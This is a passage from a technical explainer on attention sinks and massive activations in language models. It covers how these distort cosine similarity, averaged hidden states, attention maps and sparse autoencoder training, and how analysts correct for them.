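Without the shared dimension, the cosine would be 0. Even if all the other values had opposite signs in the two vectors, the cosine would be 0.42. A high cosine may therefore show only that both vectors came from the same model. Subtracting each dimension's average and dividing by its standard deviation before comparing the vectors greatly reduces the problem.

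Massive activations distort averages of hidden states over a text in a similar way. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's hidden state has a norm of about 3,000, while an ordinary token's is roughly 13. In an average over 100 tokens, the first token contributes a vector of norm about 30, and the other 99 together contribute at most about 13. Averages for unrelated texts will therefore look alike unless the analyst leaves out the sink tokens.

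### What attention maps leave out

Attention maps leave out the value vectors, so they can overstate how much a sink adds to the output. In the four full-attention models with strong visual sinks, Zhang and colleagues found that these sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention to the image, but the vector they contributed was only 3% to 16% as long as the whole attention output.

The main text sink in the same models contributed much more. It added a vector 38% to 66% as long as the whole output, which is consistent with the constant offset that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA2-7B.

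The distortion affects any program that uses the map. Zhang's team built a program that zooms in on the most-attended part of an image when the model becomes uncertain. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the crop missed the relevant object in 78% of cases when the program used the original map, and in 10% after the team removed the visual sinks. Across the seven models tested with both maps, zooming raised accuracy by an average of 2.9 points with the original map and 4.1 with the cleaned one.

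Deleting the most-attended tokens from the map risks removing tokens on the object in question. In the three models without strong visual sinks, 25% to 86% of the tokens above Zhang's attention threshold lay on that object.

### Training tools that find features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates a hidden state as a sum of a few learned patterns, or features, which researchers try to interpret. It usually learns by minimising the squared difference between the original vector and the approximation, so vectors with large magnitudes affect its training far more than those with small ones.

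Given the vector lengths in LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector would account for about 98% of the total squared length in a text of 1,024 tokens. An autoencoder could reproduce that one nearly constant vector, fail on all the others and still appear to capture 98% of the data. Analysts therefore often exclude the first token from training and evaluation, or scale all the vectors to a similar length.

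Leaving out only the first token isn't always enough, since LLaMA2-7B can also have massive activations at the first full stop or line break. Excluding every token whose hidden state has an unusually large norm would remove those too. But features learned without these tokens can't explain how the model handles its sinks, so studying sinks requires separate tools.
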